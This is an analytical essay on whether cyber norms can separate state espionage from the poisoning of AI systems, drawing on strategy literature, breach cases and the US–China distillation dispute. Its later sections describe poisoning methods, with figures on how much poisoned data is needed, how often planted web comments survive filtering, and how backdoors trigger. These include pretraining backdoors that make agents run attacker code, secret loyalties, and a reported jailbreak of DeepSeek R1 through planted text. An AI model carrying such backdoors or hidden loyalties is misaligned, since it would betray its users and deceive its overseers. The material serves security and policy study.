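# Espionage and poisoning in cyber norms: can the two be told apart, and will states define unacceptable activity more tightly?

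## Background: cyber norms, persistent engagement and the 2020 prediction

A cyber norm is a shared expectation about how states should behave in computer networks. One fairly stable norm is that states spy on one another through networks and broadly tolerate it. No comparable norm exists for poisoning, which means deliberately corrupting an artificial intelligence (AI) system's model, or the data the system learns from or consults, so that it behaves as the attacker wants. In *Poison, Persistence, and Cascade Effects* (2020), the security scholar Christopher Whyte argued that as AI spread through governments and armed forces, strategists would need to define more exactly what they would not tolerate and to separate espionage from poisoning.

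A single break-in shows how hard it is to tell espionage from poisoning. On 24 October 2026, intruders reached the development machines of Fireworks, a Californian company that sells AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers. They came in through the cloud provider that hosted the machines, ran their own program there, and accessed billing records, datasets and other AI-related data, as Greig reported in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026). Fireworks blamed cybercriminals and described the incident as theft.

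Suppose instead that the intruder works for a foreign intelligence service, and that a developer is about to train a model on the datasets. The logs show that the intruder was in the data store for three weeks and could both read and change its contents. The developer has to infer from whatever traces remain whether the intruder came to copy the data or to insert a few hundred doctored examples. Its government has to decide whether this was ordinary spying or something worse, and there is no agreed rule for judging how much worse.

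### Copying, altering and lying in wait

Security engineers sort harm to data by which of three properties it breaches. Confidentiality means nobody has read the data without permission. Integrity means nobody has altered it without permission. Availability means the data is there and usable when its owner needs it. In the imagined break-in, copying the datasets would breach confidentiality, doctoring them would breach integrity, and deleting them would breach availability.

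Cyber espionage, in these terms, compromises only confidentiality, because the spy secretly copies information without changing what the other side's systems do. A cyber attack targets integrity or availability. Poisoning is an attack on integrity, but the poisoner usually wants the model to appear to work normally, since a model that visibly breaks gets replaced.

Pre-positioning fits the scheme badly. It means gaining and keeping access to a system, such as a power company's control network, so that the intruder could disrupt it later. When defenders find the intruder, little has changed and nothing has stopped working. The intruder differs from a spy mostly in what they plan to do with the access. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, goes through forty-eight propositions about cyber conflict that Jason Healey, Divyam Nandrajog and Robert Jervis had collected.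 One is that attack is a "lesser included case of espionage". The phrase echoes criminal law, where every element of a lesser included offence is also an element of a graver one. For networks, it means roughly that a spy with enough access to read data has already done most of the work an attack requires.

### What a norm is, and how it differs from law

Law binds the states it covers even when they dislike the result. Under Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter, for example, members must refrain from the use of force, though Article 51 preserves their right to defend themselves against an armed attack. Cyber norms are usually voluntary. Ignoring one does not in itself break any law, and the only penalty is whatever other states choose to do in response.

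States have put some cyber norms in writing. A UN group of governmental experts recommended voluntary norms in 2013 and 2015, but stalled in 2017. In 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping each promised that their country would not steal intellectual property through networks for commercial gain. In *Persistent Engagement and Tacit Bargaining*, Fischerkeller (2018) counts that promise as a failure, citing later evidence that operators based in China continued such theft.

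Other norms exist only as habits, without any signed agreement. "Norm" can mean what states ought to do or merely what they have come to expect of each other. Fischerkeller's definition leans towards expectation and has two parts. The "focal point" is a feature on which everyone's attention settles, and the "boundary condition" is the range of behaviour around that feature that the parties accept or reject. For example, the global financial system could be a focal point, and "no operations against it of any kind" the boundary condition. A bad habit can also become a norm. The political scientist Richard Harknett thought this was happening with rising cyber aggression when he spoke to the trade publication C4ISRNET for *Meet the scholar challenging the cyber deterrence paradigm* (2017).

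### The case against deterrence

In 2011 the United States adopted a cyber strategy based on deterrence, the threat of consequences so severe that an adversary decides not to act. Harknett and Michael Fischerkeller, who does research for the Pentagon at the Institute for Defense Analyses, tried to overturn that strategy in *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017).

In the interview, Harknett starts with nuclear weapons. Once one aircraft with one bomb could destroy a city, no defence could make anyone safe, so strategists tried to dissuade opponents from attacking by threatening to use nuclear weapons, with the aim of never using them. This worked because nobody could hope to stop a nuclear strike. Conventional forces deter less reliably because an opponent may think it can beat them, and Harknett judged network operations less reliable still. He also thought deterrence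 set the wrong test for computer networks, since it succeeds when nothing happens and activity in networks is constant.

Fischerkeller and Harknett (2018) make the structural argument for this in *Persistent Engagement, Agreed Competition, Cyberspace Interaction Dynamics, and Escalation*. On land, borders keep states apart most of the time, but networks are interconnected, so rivals are in constant contact whether they want to be or not. Networks also keep changing as people update software and replace machines, so neither defences nor ways in last long. Each state therefore has a standing reason to keep operating, because any state that stops falls behind. Harknett calls this an "offense-persistent" environment. A defender can succeed at a given moment, but expelling one intruder does little to reduce the adversary's capacity to send another.

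Deterrence faces two further problems. A state must know whom to punish, and capable operators can hide who they are, as Fischerkeller notes in *Toward a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace* (2017). The damage also tends to accumulate through small operations. Fischerkeller and Harknett point to China's collection of data on the F-35 fighter and to North Korea's thefts through SWIFT, the messaging system that banks use for international payments. Such operations can shift the balance of power over years, but a threat to answer armed attacks does not deter them because no single one looks like an armed attack.

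Their alternative was persistent engagement, which meant contesting adversaries continuously in networks outside one's own instead of waiting to be attacked. US Cyber Command, the military command for network operations, adopted it in a vision document in March 2018. Jason Healey, in The Cipher Brief's *Triggering the New Forever War, in Cyberspace*, traced that document directly to Fischerkeller, Harknett and their colleague Emily Goldman. The three later turned the theory into a book, *Cyber Persistence Theory*, which Perkovich reviewed in *Prescribing a New Paradigm for Cyber Competition* (2022). In practice the strategy combines hardening systems at home with "defending forward", which means operating as close as possible to where the adversary's activity starts. Forward operators can see an attack coming and warn its targets, and can also cause friction, for instance by wrecking infrastructure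 that the adversary must then rebuild. FCW's *Cyber Command takes the fight abroad* (2020) reported on an article in which General Paul Nakasone, then head of the command, wrote that "defending our military networks requires executing operations outside our military networks".

### Agreed competition and tacit bargaining

The second purpose of persistent engagement was for each side to learn, through contact, where the other's limits lie. Fischerkeller and Harknett expected this learning to happen, and Whyte's prediction depends on it.

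Fischerkeller and Harknett adapted the idea of agreed competition from the Cold War strategist Herman Kahn, who wrote of an "agreed battle", a fight in which both sides hold back and so in effect agree on limits, even if neither has said so or fully understands what the other has in mind. In *What Is Agreed Competition in Cyberspace?* (2019), they argue that states already respect a floor and a ceiling. The floor is doing nothing, and the ceiling is any operation whose effects would match those of an armed attack. States stay under the ceiling out of self-interest, because crossing it would give the victim a legal ground for self-defence with conventional weapons, and because they can get much of what they want without a war.

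In 2019, states had not yet settled what was permitted between the floor and the ceiling. Fischerkeller and Harknett added that the United States had not accepted Chinese theft of intellectual property, Russian interference in elections or North Korean bank robbery, even though these things kept happening. They expected the rules to emerge through tacit bargaining, in which states reach an understanding through actions and reactions instead of words. For example, one state's hackers might copy documents for years and meet only routine resistance, then start wiping disks and find their own servers down within a day. After several rounds of this, both sides would have a fair idea of what is permitted.

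Fischerkeller's 2018 paper is largely an attempt to apply the economist Thomas Schelling's theory of tacit bargaining to computer networks. Schelling had noticed that the United States and the Soviet Union followed certain rules they had never negotiated. American bombers on patrol stayed on their own side of lines that Soviet observers could presumably recognise, and neither country jammed the other's military communications. Schelling thought the understanding mattered whether or not anyone had signed a text.

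But not every limit can emerge this way. Schelling thought that a tacit limit had to be simple and obvious, and to mark a difference of kind rather than degree. "No nuclear weapons" can hold as a limit, but "only small nuclear weapons" probably cannot, because no size stands out as the natural place to stop. Fischerkeller found that American policy failed this test. He took six kinds of forbidden activity from two executive orders and a 2018 bill in Congress, sorted them by whether they concerned confidentiality, integrity or availability, and found them full of phrases such as "significant disruption", which are matters of degree. The Obama administration had deliberately kept its thresholds vague so that adversaries would not operate just beneath them. That may make sense for deterrence, but it is close to the opposite of what Schelling recommended for tacit bargaining.

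One of Fischerkeller's examples comes close to the distinction Whyte would later want. He suggested that China might accept foreign spies reading the systems behind its Great Firewall, which censors the Chinese internet, but resist anything that altered or disabled them. This separates espionage from tampering, but only for one system. The rule he offered as an example for nuclear command networks, as for global finance, would also bar spying.

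Fischerkeller and Harknett thought agreed competition could go wrong in several ways. Some states might try to make seriously disruptive operations seem normal. Uncertainty about what was acceptable could lead to unintended escalation. And a state that kept losing might decide that war was the better option. Critics doubted from the start that forward operations would have any calming effect, and this dispute bears on the last of Whyte's steps.

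### Whyte's argument in five steps

Whyte, then an assistant professor at Virginia Commonwealth University, asked what AI would do to this scheme. He presented a first version, *Problems of Poison* (2020), at a conference and published the full one in the winter 2020 issue of *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. Throughout the article, he objects that persistent engagement has "no concrete method of communication other than conflict actions themselves". If states can communicate only through their actions, an action that the other side cannot interpret is a serious problem.

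He distinguishes two ways of attacking an AI system. An input attack feeds deceptive inputs to a finished system without touching its training data or the model. His example is a piece of tape on a computer monitor that leads a security camera to register the screen as always on. Poisoning gets at what the system has learned. The article does not set its argument out as a list, but it comes to this:

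1. Persistent engagement treats espionage as acceptable. The strategy aims to push back against aggression, and Whyte writes that it holds spying apart from the conduct it is trying to suppress.

2. Growing reliance on AI gives states reasons to tamper with their rivals' AI. When AI helps to guard networks, assess threats and decide where forces go, corrupting it through a network has effects far outside the network. Whyte imagines an adversary that wants to skew NATO's analysis of its military movements. It could park decoy vehicles in a field, the traditional method, or it could tamper with the data on which NATO trains its systems.

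3. Tampering may look even less aggressive than spying. An investigator who finds a probe can rarely tell whether it belongs to routine espionage or to the start of an attack, and interference with AI adds another possibility. Whyte reimagines Stuxnet, the malicious program that struck Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, against defenders who use AI to watch their network. The malware slowly raises the traffic to certain machines at quiet hours, until the defending model has learned to regard it as normal. Nobody has stolen a file and nothing has broken.

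4. Strategists will therefore have to define unacceptable activity more tightly, in a way that "parses apart espionage from poisoning operations". They can do this by demonstration, which means answering some operations and letting others pass, or by explicit declaration.

5. A threatened rule set will prompt assertive action to stabilise the competition. Whyte compares agreed competition to a market in which an invisible hand is supposed to bring behaviour into balance. Players have to know the limits of the game and trust that the limits hold. If poisoning undermines that trust, states will probably act to restore it.

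Steps one, four and five all come from a single paragraph of a long article, and its wording is more guarded than a summary suggests. Whyte writes that strategists "will be forced" to tighten their definitions if low-level operations begin to threaten core capabilities more than they did in 2020, which he calls likely. He does not say what the assertive action would consist of or promise that it would succeed. It would aim for stability and would add "yet another layer of complex calculation" to daily operations.

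Elsewhere in the article he is more pessimistic about norms in general. He suggests that forces equipped with AI would study the other side's attempts to shape their behaviour and learn which kinds of aggression are least likely to be penalised. He expects this to work against fixed norms of any sort, which is somewhat at odds with the forecast of tighter definitions.

Whyte reasons from the logic of the strategy and offers no data. His examples of poisoning are hypothetical, and he cites no case of one state poisoning another's AI. The following sections test each step of his argument against definitions, technical findings, law and state conduct up to December 2026.

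## What counts as espionage, and how far states tolerate it

Whyte's argument starts from the claim that persistent engagement treats espionage as acceptable. If that claim is wrong, strategists have no permitted activity to distinguish poisoning from. "Acceptable" can mean that states expect espionage and seldom punish it severely, or that they have agreed to tolerate it. Their conduct since 2015 shows that they expect it, but not that they have agreed to tolerate it.

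### Copying, and who benefits from it

An operation is cyber espionage if it secretly copies data, whoever carries it out and whatever the target. The term therefore covers operations by contractors as well as intelligence officers, and against factories as well as ministries.

The definition has to allow for some changes to the target's systems, though, because spies usually have to alter something to get in and stay in. They create an account, install a program or delete log entries. In the SolarWinds operation of 2020, Russian operators hid their code in a legitimate software update. That was still espionage, because the customers' systems kept working and the hidden code served to let data out. A changed file therefore doesn't prove that an intruder wanted more than information.

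The United States has long tried to exclude one kind of copying, theft for commercial gain, from this category. Stealing a fighter aircraft's design to learn how to shoot it down may look identical in the logs to stealing a turbine's design so that a domestic manufacturer can undersell its inventor. The difference is who uses the design afterwards. In 2011 Washington announced that it wanted the world to recognise persistent theft of intellectual property as unlawful. China and the leaders of the G20 group of large economies accepted a similar commitment in 2015.

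These promises have not become law. *Peacetime cyber espionage*, an entry in the International cyber law: interactive toolkit published by NATO's cyber defence centre, reports the prevailing opinion that customary law does not ban economic espionage. (Customary law consists of rules that states follow because they believe they are obliged to.) At least one scholar, Russell Buchan, disagrees, but most of the authorities the entry cites see no general legal difference between commercial and military espionage. The UN expert group left the subject out of its 2015 norms. Lawyers also disagree about whether the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property protects trade secrets against a foreign state's spies.

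American strategists see a limit to acceptable espionage. A 2019 Lawfare critique of the concept of agreed competition described Chinese theft of intellectual property as an unacceptable hostile act that was neither "agreed" nor "competition".

The commercial exception is the closest precedent for what Whyte has in mind, since it tries to separate one forbidden practice from a larger tolerated one. One weakness is that a victim cannot tell from its own network who will use a stolen design, and may have to wait years for a suspiciously similar product to appear. A rule against poisoning would not share this weakness, because whether somebody altered the victim's data is a fact about the victim's own systems, though it may be hard to establish.

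### What the law leaves open

The usual legal starting point is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which gives a group of experts' view of how existing international law applies to cyber operations. It does not bind states. Under its Rule 32, peacetime cyber espionage "does not per se violate international law", but the method might. If a spy copies a hospital's records and then crashes its network, the copying alone would break no general rule of international law, but the crash might.

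According to the International cyber law: interactive toolkit, a majority of the experts thought that an otherwise unlawful operation stays unlawful when it is carried out as espionage, while a minority thought espionage created an exception for certain operations. Even that exception would probably rarely cover data poisoning, because corrupting a rival's data is not normally a way of gathering intelligence. Which rules a given method might break, such as sovereignty and non-intervention, is a separate and much-disputed question.

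National law is stricter than international law. Most countries criminalise foreign spying against them but authorise and regulate their own agencies' spying abroad. A government can therefore prosecute a foreign hacker for the same work its own employees do, without contradicting its own law. International law has no general rule against espionage, but this falls short of permission because it also does not protect spies from being stopped or punished.

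### From salutes to sanctions

State practice was at its most tolerant after hackers stole records from the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps files on federal employees. In 2015 the government disclosed that the hackers, whom American officials linked to China, had taken almost 22 million records. *There Are Too Many Red Lines in Cyberspace* (Smeets, 2019) lists among them fingerprints from 5.6 million people, data on intelligence and military personnel, and security clearance forms on which applicants had disclosed drug use, alcohol addiction and money troubles. Combined with data from other breaches, such as those at the insurer Anthem and the hotel chain Marriott, the files could help China build a database of American intelligence officers, including whom they meet and where they travel.

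James Clapper, then the director of national intelligence, responded that "you have to salute the Chinese for what they did". He added that the United States would not have hesitated given the same opportunity. Michael Hayden, a former head of both the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), said much the same about taking such data from China. Many members of Congress, however, wanted reprisals, but Smeets records that no retaliation followed.

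These are good evidence of what intelligence professionals expect of one another, but weaker evidence of what a government will tolerate. In 2018 the Justice Department charged two hackers it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, partly over a break-in to a US Navy personnel database. In 2020 it charged members of the Chinese military over the theft of data on about 145 million Americans from the credit agency Equifax. Neither case fits neatly under commercial theft, and both included charges over the kind of data theft that Clapper had saluted.

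The SolarWinds hack made the disagreement public. The security firm FireEye disclosed in December 2020 that hackers had compromised many government and private networks through software from SolarWinds, an American company. Anne Neuberger, a deputy national security adviser to President Joe Biden, called the operation "more than a single incident of espionage", citing its scale and the risk that it could become disruptive.

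The political scientist Erica Lonergan disagreed in *Was SolarWinds a Different Type of Cyber Espionage?* (2021), arguing that an intrusion with no disruptive or destructive effect is not an attack. The SolarWinds hackers had compromised tens of thousands of networks, but their aim may have been much narrower, such as collecting particular emails. If so, the operation was strategically damaging but still routine state behaviour. States also have customary ways of responding to espionage, which officials sometimes call "Moscow rules", and can show that a rival has gone too far by responding more forcefully than usual.

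Lonergan distinguished espionage from sabotage because officials who confuse them may choose the wrong response. A government that has suffered an intelligence failure needs better defences and counterintelligence, whereas one that fears sabotage may need to threaten retaliation. Lonergan therefore advised the administration to tell Russia that espionage fell below the threshold of what the United States considered unacceptable. She was willing to consider a norm against very large operations on the software supply chain, but only if the United States followed it too.

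In April 2021 the United States formally blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service for the SolarWinds compromise and imposed sanctions. American and British officials assessed that the hackers had most likely wanted intelligence, but the US Treasury justified the sanctions by citing the "scope and scale" of the compromise and Russia's record of disruptive operations. The same package also punished election interference, so nobody outside the government can say how much of it was a response to spying. Thomas Rid, a scholar of information operations, asked how SolarWinds differed from the best operations of the United States and its closest intelligence partners. Paul Kolbe, a former CIA officer, thought the Americans did the same thing on an even larger scale.

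Scholars disagree about whether spying on a large enough scale can become something else. In the roundtable *Cyber Conflict as an Intelligence Contest*, the historian Michael Warner argued that it can, and that networks allow collection on a scale beyond intelligence work. Fischerkeller and Harknett, the theorists of persistent engagement, agreed, but other participants did not see why more spying should be a different activity. Scale is a poor basis for a tacit limit because it is a matter of degree, which is the defect Schelling identified.

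The reaction to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that broke into American telephone companies, resembled the reaction to SolarWinds more than the one to OPM. US officials made the campaign public in 2024. The group had collected records of who called whom, intercepted some communications of political figures, and reached systems the companies use for court-ordered wiretaps. Although this was very traditional espionage, Senator Mark Warner, then chair of the Senate intelligence committee, called it the worst telecommunications hack in the country's history, and in January 2025 the Treasury imposed sanctions on a Chinese company it tied to the group. Fears of sabotage were mainly about another group, Volt Typhoon, which had sought access to infrastructure.

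Public penalties for large-scale spying have increased since 2015 but are still modest. Sanctions on a contractor and charges against people who will probably never stand trial are far milder than the response a destructive attack would draw. Covert responses, if there are any, are much harder to count.

### A breach of the spies themselves

On 24 November 2026 the *New York Times* reported that hackers had breached a system that the CIA and at least two other American intelligence agencies use to analyse open-source material, such as social media posts, satellite images and data from commercial brokers. The story, which The Straits Times carried as *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), describes what looks like a routine spying case. Unnamed sources said that the intruders had exposed unclassified information but had not endangered classified material.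 Investigators did not know who was responsible. Some early signs pointed to China, including the apparent use of Artex, an AI hacking tool that a Chinese engineer had released earlier in the year. But Artex had been publicly available since July, and security researchers had linked it to scores of attacks on businesses, so its apparent use is weak evidence that a government was responsible.

Other large outlets reported the breach in the same way. The Associated Press report, Cooper (2026), *An unclassified CIA system was breached in a cyberattack, AP source says*, states near the top that no classified information was involved and adds that the agency had resolved the problem. *Newsweek*'s account, Backus and Miller (2026), *CIA hacked in cybersecurity breech*, also doesn't identify the culprit or the method. The headlines and opening lines use the word "cyberattack", although the reporting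 describes exposed data and no damage.

None of the officials in these stories threatened a response. The CIA declined to comment. Two days earlier, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was asked about a different breach, of an FBI crime database, and said the bureau was dealing with it "in the ordinary course". This calm fits the view that governments expect to be spied on, but it is limited evidence because a government cannot threaten an intruder it has not identified.

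The *Times* and the Associated Press both discuss what the intruders may have seen, and an official told the *Times* that critical capabilities had not been disrupted. In security engineering terms, these points concern confidentiality and availability. Neither story mentions whether anyone had checked the data for alterations, which is what matters for poisoning. Reporters and their sources apparently assumed that the only concern in a breach of a spy agency is what information got out. Yet analysts combine this material with other intelligence to form their judgements, which makes the system a plausible place for an adversary to plant something false, though there is no sign that anyone did.

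### Smeets's objection: almost nothing is acceptable

The most serious challenge to Whyte's starting point came in 2019, a year before his article, when the security scholar Max Smeets argued that American cyber strategy had acquired too many red lines. He thought that after the strategic shift of 2018, it was hard to find anything an adversary was still allowed to do. Commentators and lawmakers had previously complained that US officials set too few limits or failed to enforce them.

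The argument's first premise is that, under persistent engagement, the United States wants to stop any operation that weakens its global position, alone or in combination with others. The second is that rational adversaries run only operations that bring them some strategic advantage, which can include weakening the United States. Agreed competition must therefore consist of operations that help the adversary without hurting the United States, and there are very few of those. It also excludes operations with an uncertain purpose, since an adversary might link them to others later.

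On this reasoning, an OPM-style theft would come "at the top of the list" of what Cyber Command would not tolerate. It stays below the level of an armed attack but has great strategic effect, and persistent engagement was meant to counter that combination. Smeets could think of only one operation that passed both tests. China had flooded the code-sharing site GitHub with traffic to suppress two pages that helped Chinese readers get round censorship. This served the Chinese government at home and did the United States no strategic harm.

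These examples reverse Whyte's premise, because the worst offence on the list is copying and the only tolerable operation is disruption. If Smeets is right, American strategists sort operations by how much power they shift. They would have little reason to ask whether an intruder was spying or poisoning, because a large theft could be worse than a small act of poisoning.

This reading of the strategy's texts is more convincing than Whyte's. Whyte says that persistent engagement treats espionage separately, as "acceptable", but cites no source for this. A page earlier he cites Smeets's article for the point that acceptable behaviour is unclear, without mentioning that the article's leading example of unacceptable behaviour is a case of espionage. The strategy's theorists also give him little support. Fischerkeller and Harknett had used China's collection of data on the F-35 fighter to illustrate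 the harm that deterrence failed to prevent. In their reply to Smeets, *Through Persistent Engagement, the U.S. Can Influence ‘Agreed Competition’*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2019) granted that American concern had widened to include campaigns that achieve strategic results without war.

But Smeets goes too far in treating whatever the United States would like to prevent as a red line, since every state would like to prevent anything that helps its rivals. A limit exists only where a state will accept some loss or risk to enforce it, and the United States accepted less over SolarWinds and Salt Typhoon than one would expect for the top item on a list of intolerable acts. The premise that an adversary's gain is America's loss also has exceptions in espionage. A government that learns from stolen documents that no attack is coming may calm down, which benefits everyone.

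The first step holds only in a weaker form. States expect espionage, international law does not forbid it as such, and senior officials have admitted that they would do the same. But states also resist it and now punish some of the larger cases. For Whyte's purposes, it may be enough that spying usually draws a milder response than sabotage, since that gives both sides a reason to care which one they are facing. This partial tolerance makes the tighter definition harder to write, however. To separate poisoning from espionage in public, the United States would have to say that poisoning is unacceptable and, at least by implication, that spying is acceptable. After SolarWinds, although Lonergan was urging the administration to set its threshold for unacceptable activity above espionage, it imposed sanctions for an operation that it had itself assessed as intelligence collection.

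### Distillation: copying without a break-in

In 2026 the United States and China fell out over distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer can do this without breaking into anyone's systems. It sends the stronger model a large number of questions, keeps the best answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, which they used to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, which AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model does, but it can transfer selected skills to a smaller and cheaper system.

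On 8 September 2026, the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale, as Stan reported in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears* (2026). The US government called the practice "aggressive, malicious and targeted" and alleged that the Chinese government knew about it, according to China Economic Review's *China warns of retaliation against US AI distillation allegations* (2026). One US official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one of several factors, along with better engineering, algorithms and data.

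China's commerce ministry replied that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and that calling it an attack showed a double standard. It promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, Chen and Li (2026) reported in the state-run *Global Times* article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. In July, the ministry had already said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026).

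Distillation is not cyber espionage as defined here. The provider's own system sends each answer to a customer who asked for it, and the customer never obtains the model weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. A customer who uses a false name to get round a ban comes closer to spying, but the deception is about who is asking and why. Distillation also does not become espionage just because a government knows about it, since a state that lets its companies break a contract is not running an intelligence operation by doing so.

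The American grievance is better described as unfair competition, at least where a company breaks the provider's terms. OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic forbids training competing systems without permission. The Chinese reply is a persuasive argument that the technique itself is not malicious, but it does not rebut the complaint about terms, because using a common technique can still breach a contract.

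Distillation is not poisoning either, since the American model works exactly as it did before. Whyte expected AI to make strategists more exact about corruption, but here three security agencies applied the language of hostile activity to a form of copying that Reuters describes as legal. The two governments got slightly closer in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, US officials warned that some of the conduct could amount to theft of intellectual property. AsiaOne reported that Chinese officials defended distillation as standard practice but said they were open to acting where it did amount to such theft. They made no concrete commitments.

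## What counts as poisoning, and what it takes to do it

Whyte's second step is that states will have reasons to tamper with their rivals' AI, and it assumes they will also have the means. Both claims are easier to defend in 2026 than they were in 2020, but laboratory experiments have gone much further than any known state operation. States have demonstrably tried only the crudest method, which is to fill the public web with text in the hope that chatbots will repeat it.

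Governments' growing use of AI has given attackers more reason to poison it. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, report that 64% of US federal employees use AI daily or several times a week, and that the potential value of the Pentagon's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. They imagine Chinese intelligence corrupting a single coding model in 2028. This would put flaws into the software of banks, defence contractors and government agencies all at once, whereas spies once had to break into systems one at a time. They consider states the most likely attackers, though they also see the risk of retaliation against a state that is caught as a restraint.

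### Poisoning and its neighbours

If an army paints its lorries so that an enemy drone's software mistakes them for buses, that is an input attack, and the software will still classify unpainted lorries correctly. Slipping mislabelled photographs into the software's training data would instead be poisoning, and every copy of the software would make the same error until somebody retrained it. A backdoor often combines the two, since the attacker poisons the model first and may later have to feed it the trigger.

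Ordinary sabotage stops a system or visibly damages it, for instance by wiping the machines a developer uses to train its models. A saboteur can also poison a model to make it less capable. Banerjee and Aarne call this model sabotage and contrast it with model subversion, in which the model keeps working but serves the attacker.

Propaganda is harder to separate from poisoning, because the same article can mislead a reader and train a model. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese-language part of a large open training set for text that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found close matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the total, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. They then gave Llama 2, an older open model, extra training on scripted news articles. After 6,400 articles, almost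 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's.

Waight and colleagues believe this influence has so far been "indirect and unintentional". The Chinese government wrote the articles for Chinese readers, and AI companies collected them because they were plentiful and free. This is not poisoning as defined here, because poisoning has to be deliberate. But it suggests that a state with a large press could deliberately bias foreign models without hacking anyone.

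### From a worse model to a disloyal one

The crudest poisoning makes the model worse at its job, which the developer will probably notice in its usual tests. A politically biased model is more useful to a foreign government, but Banerjee and Aarne think evaluators can expose the bias fairly easily by asking the model many political questions. Removing the bias is harder, because developers can rarely trace it to particular training examples.

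Backdoors are more worrying because the model can pass every test that doesn't include the trigger. In one example, a drone works normally until it sees a certain marking on the battlefield, then fails to engage.

A model with a secret loyalty would look for ways to advance the attacker's interests in any situation, without needing a trigger. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the most serious long-term threat. They judged that the models of the time lacked the situational awareness and agency for it, but might soon acquire them. They were also unsure whether planting text on the web could instil such a loyalty, since doing so may take more precise changes than that method allows.

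### Public web text

Developers build a large language model in stages. In the first and largest, called pretraining, the model learns to predict text from an enormous collection, most of it from the public web. Anyone can publish on the web, so an attacker can poison this data without breaking into the developer's systems.

Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to control a fixed share of a model's training text, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities tested whether a fixed number of documents would be enough (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). They trained models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's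 weights). Larger models got proportionally more text, so the largest was trained on more than 20 times as much as the smallest. The team mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents and trained 72 models in total, three for each set-up.

The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked on models of every size tested, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The team measured how unpredictable the models' writing became after the trigger. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text, and the successful attacks produced rises of more than 200. In a smaller experiment with a backdoor that switched a model from English to German, the number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the data.

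Gibberish suits researchers because they can measure it in a half-finished model, but a spy would have little use for it, because the user notices at once and the attacker causes only a nuisance. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they state that they did not demonstrate a successful attack from start to finish. Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a few documents can poison a model of any size, which goes well beyond the evidence from models of up to 13 billion parameters and one nonsensical behaviour.

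A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor that an intelligence service might want. They poisoned the pretraining text of models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train each one into an agent that types commands on a computer. The backdoor made the agent download and run a program of the attacker's choosing. One trigger was a file path containing a particular company's name, so the victim's own computer could supply it. With this trigger, the largest agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The poisoned agents never issued the malicious command on a standard set of ordinary tasks, and they did about as well as clean models on tests of ability.

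So a useful backdoor can survive later training, but it took far more poison. The 92.7% result required poisoning 0.1% of the training text, or roughly half a million documents. With 2,500 documents and a rarer trigger, which generally worked less well, the figure fell to 1.4% of prompts in a single run. Those 2,500 short documents contained about as much text as the 250 longer ones in the 2025 study, so the 250-document figure does not carry over to the more useful behaviour.

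The attacker also has to get the text into the training set. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated the chance that a comment left under a web page would get in. They detected comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled. Of the test comments they inserted into saved copies of such pages, 71.9% survived the conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the junk filters. Multiplying these figures gives a chance of about 0.13% per page. An attacker who wanted 250 documents in the training set would have to try nearly 200,000 pages, which is within reach of automated posting. The estimate rests on one openly published set of filters, and commercial developers may use stricter ones.

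Graf and colleagues also tested whether planted comments could make a model prefer one brand to another, such as Boeing to Airbus. In their largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the training text raised the preference for the favoured brand from 52.5% to 71.5%. Further training on clean conversations reduced it to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a model that was never poisoned. The bias faded more in larger models, whereas Hu and colleagues found that larger models kept more of the backdoor. But *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which planted beliefs outlasted later training, so how well a bias lasts remains unsettled.

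An attacker who posts text publicly may therefore plant a bias or backdoor in a model, but has little control over whether the attempt works. Banerjee and Aarne call this a "spray and pray" operation. They cite one apparent success outside the laboratory, in which a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories and later used it to get past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. The account comes from the hacker and a co-author.

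### Bought, labelled and fine-tuning data

Developers also pay contractors to write examples, label images and judge which of two answers is better. An attacker could bribe or infiltrate the contractor without accessing the developer's network. Souly and colleagues mention this route but add that researchers have studied its practicality less than that of poisoning the public web. The attacker could gain a lot, because a model learns from labels what counts as right. According to the TrojAI report, an attacker who corrupts the human judgements used in training can plant a trigger that works as a universal override.

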